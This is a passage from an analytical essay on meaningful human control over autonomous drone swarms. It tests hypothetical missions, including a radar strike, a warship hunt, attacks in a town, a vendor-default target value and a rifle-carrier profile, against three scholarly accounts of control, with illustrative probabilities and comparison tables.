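Levels 1 and 2 are their default, and states would have to agree internationally on any exception. A swarm out of contact is at level 5, which they reject unless the limits on space and time are so tight that every targeting decision traces back to a person.

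Five questions cover most of what these accounts require. Could the commander have listed the likely attacks? Would a different judgement before launch have changed the outcome? Were the facts behind the orders still true when the drones struck? Could anyone make the legal assessment in advance? Could the commander still withdraw the order after launch?

### A radar and a group of warships

Suppose the commander sends all four drones against one radar at a surveyed position, with orders to strike within twenty minutes. The auction determines little more than the order in which they attack. Because there is only one target, the commander can list the likely attacks, and a lawyer can assess the target before take-off. If the commander had judged that the radar wasn't worth attacking, the drones would have stayed on the ground. Using the earlier figure of a 1% chance per hour that something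 happens to make the commander spare the radar, the chance over twenty minutes is about 0.3%.

Even with a surveyed position, the drones may not find the right object. At 60 kilometres an hour they cover 20 kilometres in that time, and with GPS jammed they may be 400 metres from their calculated position. They then have to find the radar by camera in a circle of about half a square kilometre. If the rate of false attacks is 0.01 per square kilometre, Jacques's formula gives a 0.5% chance that a drone searching the whole circle attacks something else. A radar parked in a depot full of similar trailers would be much harder to identify.

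This mission would probably be acceptable under all three accounts. Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss missiles launched together at a specific line of enemy tanks. The missiles coordinate to avoid hitting the same tank. They place such an attack at level 1 because a person chose the tanks. The radar strike is similar. However, Amoroso and Tamburrini treat swarming as a strong reason for more control, and want a person to confirm that nothing has changed before a weapon strikes a planned target. A swarm out of contact can't get that confirmation, but little is likely to have changed after twenty minutes.

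Suppose a navy closes an area of sea for six hours and sends four drones to attack frigates first, then corvettes, then patrol boats. These are the kinds of limits on scope that the UN draft describes. If ten enemy warships are inside, the drones could attack any of 210 sets of four. The commander can't say which set, but can list all ten ships and check that each is a lawful target. A commander who decided that patrol boats weren't worth sinking could spare them by removing that type from the priority order.

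How the navy closes the area matters. Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, count keeping civilians out of an area for the length of an operation as a form of control, along with limits on the weapon and human supervision. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven similarly suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't deal safely with cyclists. But announcing a closure doesn't guarantee that every boat has left. A fishing boat with a broken radio may still be there because its crew never heard the announcement.

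The six hours also matter because a warship may do something in that time that would make the commander spare it, such as stopping to pull survivors from the water. If each of the four warships has a 1% chance of doing so each hour, and all four attacks come at the end, there is a 21% chance that the commander would have called off at least one.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would reject this mission. In places without civilians, such as the high seas, they allow a program to select crewed targets only if a person approves each attack. They consider the British Brimstone missile, which in one mode searches a "kill box" drawn by an operator and hits targets it finds there, a borderline case, but conclude that the missile, not the operator, appears to choose the target. Brimstone can't loiter, so its operator has to be confident that a target is in the box or risk wasting the missile. Operators of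 drones that can search for six hours don't need that confidence. In 2007 the Royal Air Force asked for a version of Brimstone that lets people select the target by laser, because the autonomous mode didn't fit the rules of engagement in Afghanistan.

Horowitz and Scharre's requirements are easier to meet here, since the commander knows the area, the ship types and the weapon. The commander has decided that any of the ten ships may be sunk, and the software selects which four. The commander has at least considered every ship at risk, though this is less than deciding on each attack.

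### The invented mission over a town

The radar, launcher and truck might instead be in a town, with the family's house beside the launcher, and the drones might fly for six hours. The commander can still name the three targets, but can't list the conditions in which the drones will attack them. The launcher may move to another street, and the truck may be delivering bread when a drone reaches it.

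A different judgement about the family might not change the attack either, since the swarm sends one drone at the launcher whether the penalty per expected death is 0.5 points or 5. This isn't necessarily a failure of tracking, because an officer who came to care more about the family might still order the attack. Fischer and Ravizza require a process to respond to strong reasons, but not to every change in them. Tracking fails if the software drops the launcher as a target only when the penalty exceeds 5.28 points and the commander would have dropped it at 2.

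Some changes in a town are predictable. Suppose an attack on the launcher would cause 0.1 expected deaths in the afternoon, when the family is out, and 0.5 at night. At 8 points per death, the software attacks the launcher if it uses the afternoon figure but not if it uses the night figure. Drones that take off at two o'clock and strike at eight therefore need both figures and a clock to select the right one. But if neighbours have moved into the house to shelter from shelling, both figures are wrong, and so is the legal assessment of the attack.

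Roorda, a writer on military targeting, argued that commanders keep enough control if they follow NATO's targeting procedures before launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree that a person can control a weapon from a distance in space and time, but reply that a procedure requiring commanders to understand a weapon doesn't ensure that they do. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous drone, including whether civilians may be present, whether the enemy could take over the software and whether the staff could switch the drone off at once. The staff could not switch off a swarm that was out of contact.

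They conclude that a weapon which starts attacks without supervision in an unstructured environment is outside meaningful human control. Amoroso and Tamburrini reach the same conclusion, arguing that a state owes civilians a duty of care, which its officers can't carry out once they have no influence over the weapon. Horowitz and Scharre's answer depends on what the commander knows. A recent photograph of the street might give the commander enough information for the first half-hour of an attack, but is unlikely to be enough by the sixth hour.

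### A value nobody chose

In this case the mission is back in open country, without the house. The captain enters 10 for the radar and 6 for the launcher but leaves the truck at the vendor's default of 3, and nobody opens the settings again. As in the earlier example, valuing the truck at 3 sends the fourth drone to it instead of the launcher. The attack breaks no order, because the truck is on the commander's list, and a lawyer may have cleared it as a target. Nobody ran a simulation, though a single run would have revealed the attack.

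The commander's judgement had no effect on this setting, since the file would still have held a 3 if the commander had thought the truck was worth only 1. If the commander would also have picked 3, the setting matches by luck. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by detecting snow in the background. It worked well until it was shown a husky in the snow. Similarly, the default of 3 suits the commander only until the commander's view of the truck changes.

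Responsibility for the attack is harder to assign. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will handle them, while commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon because they lack training. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so tracing fails. Similarly, the vendor's engineers may know that 3 is a placeholder and expect every customer to replace it, while the commander assumes that the software prompts for missing values.

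But their definition also covers people who were "in the position to understand" the system, and the captain could have opened the settings. They say pilots must check, or have others check, that an aircraft's systems will let them do their duty, and designers must not make such checks too difficult. By that standard, the captain is at fault if the default was on the first screen, and the vendor if it was several menus down.

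Modern War Institute's *What Is Meaningful Human Control, Anyway?* argues for also counting the control that designers and campaign planners exercise earlier in a weapon's life. That would help identify who made the mistake. But if none of these people thought about attacking the truck, their contributions together don't amount to a decision to attack it.

There may have been no right value to find. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, argues that reasons often fail to show that one option is better than another or that the two are equally good. In such cases, giving each reason a precise weight may assume a unit of measurement that doesn't exist. He imagines software that calculates the best punishment for soldiers who mutiny over unpaid wages, and calls the idea absurd. Comparing a supply truck to a fifth of a radar may be just as artificial.

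Kozlovski describes the philosopher Ruth Chang's proposal that people facing such a choice can commit to one option and so give themselves a reason to take it. A captain who thought about the truck and settled on 3 would have made such a commitment. The vendor's default leads to the same attack without anyone making that commitment. Kozlovski also suggests that software could detect these cases and pass them to a person. For a swarm, the software would have to do this before launch, for instance by warning the captain that 3 is close to 2.4, the point at which the plan changes.

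### A profile that matches armed people

Suppose now that the target profile is "a person carrying a rifle" and the drones search a valley for an hour. The commander can't list the likely attacks, because nobody knows who will be outside with a rifle. Imagine that 100 people in the valley are carrying rifles: 60 enemy fighters, 30 farmers protecting their animals, and 10 local police. Software that recognised every rifle perfectly would still select 40 people who are not enemy fighters.

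The software has no measurement that separates a policeman from a fighter. A commander who learned that police were patrolling could therefore act on a different judgement about them only by removing the whole profile or closing part of the valley. Within an hour, a fighter may also have been wounded or be on his way to surrender his rifle. The legal assessment depends on facts about individuals that don't exist at launch.

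Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that weapons would have to distinguish civilians who appear to have joined the fighting from other civilians, and doubt that current systems are flexible enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini would object even if the weapons were accurate, because they hold that people under attack lose any chance of appealing to a shared humanity when a machine makes the decision. Where civilians are absent, they would let a program select people as targets only if a person then checks whether anyone is wounded or surrendering. Their example is the border between the two Koreas, where South Korea has used a sentry robot that can reportedly fire autonomously, although apparently nobody had activated that mode.

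Horowitz and Scharre have no separate rule for attacks on people. A commander might know enough to meet their standard if the drones searched a fenced strip that only soldiers could enter, unless somebody surrendered. The commander wouldn't know enough if the drones searched an ordinary valley.

### Results, and where the accounts disagree

| Mission | Could the commander list the likely attacks? | Would a different judgement have changed the outcome? | Were the facts still true? | Could the legal assessment come first? | Could the commander withdraw the order? |
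|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One radar, twenty minutes | Yes | Yes | Almost certainly | Yes | No |
| Warship types, closed sea, six hours | All the possible targets, but not the four attacked | Yes, for a whole type | Probably, for each ship | Yes, if no civilians are inside | No |
| Invented mission over a town | The targets, but not the conditions | Sometimes | Often not by the end | For the radar, but not the launcher | No |
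| Truck with the default value | Yes, but nobody did | No | Yes, about the truck itself | Yes | No |
| Armed people | No | Only for everyone with a rifle | Often not | No | No |

The last column is the same for every mission, so withdrawal alone doesn't separate them. The difference that matters is how much can change while the order can't be withdrawn. The chance of something happening that would make the commander stop was 0.3% for the radar and 26% after six hours for the truck in the earlier example.

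None of the three works considers these missions, so the judgements below are inferences from what each requires:

| Mission | Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven | Horowitz and Scharre | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radar | Controlled | Controlled | Controlled, as a narrow exception |
| Warship types | Controlled, if someone understands the drones' limits | Probably controlled | Not controlled |
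| Town | Not controlled | Doubtful, and worse with time | Not controlled |
| Default value | Not controlled | Not controlled | Not controlled |
| Armed people | Not controlled | Not controlled in an ordinary valley | Not controlled |

The sharpest disagreement is over the warships, where a person has approved the whole class of targets but nobody has picked a particular one. Horowitz and Scharre say that a commander who sets the rules of engagement exercises meaningful control at the most abstract level, but they acknowledge that they haven't settled whether that level is enough. If it were, a swarm hunting armed people could also pass if the commander had written the rules carefully. But in their example of troops clearing a building, the senior commander sets the rules, a local commander authorises the mission and each soldier decides whether to fire, whereas a swarm that loses contact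 has only the decisions made at the top.

*Lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS)* (2025) is stricter than any of the three. It argues for prohibiting weapons that leave people out of the loop, while accepting some that people supervise. Read literally, this would rule out even the radar strike. That seems too strict for a twenty-minute flight to a target that a person chose, unless a link was available and the commander didn't use it.

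### Whether human crews would do better

Defenders of swarms can reply that human crews under standing rules would fail many of the same questions. Horowitz and Scharre supply most of the evidence. Soldiers entering a room may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. A pilot who fires at an aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on sensors and computers, and one who bombs a planned target may have had no part in choosing it. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of researchers, proposed requiring commanders to have full awareness of the target area and a means of stopping an attack. Horowitz and Scharre answer that people have fought without such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult.

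The reply is right that a person's presence isn't enough. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* makes the same point about operators who are merely "in the kill chain". They often have an incomplete picture and little time, and tend to accept what the machine recommends. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted a wrong label, and the crew at Kunduz fired on a hospital they had watched for 68 minutes.

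But at Kunduz somebody could have stopped the attack at any time, and investigators could ask why nobody did. A chance to hold fire has some value even if people use it badly. Suppose that in 26 of every 100 attacks on trucks, something happens after launch that would make the commander hold fire, and that a crew notices and holds fire in half of these cases. The crew then avoids 13 attacks that a swarm would make. The swarm would still have the better record if the crew made more than 13 additional mistakes, such as confusing one truck with another. For the radar after twenty minutes, the crew would avoid only about one unwanted attack in every 600, so a swarm that was slightly more accurate could have the better record.

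The comparison therefore supports using a swarm against the radar much more than over the town. It also has to be between similar kinds of attack. A crew that attacks a planned target without looking at it again does about what the swarm does, and the decision belongs mainly to whoever planned the strike.
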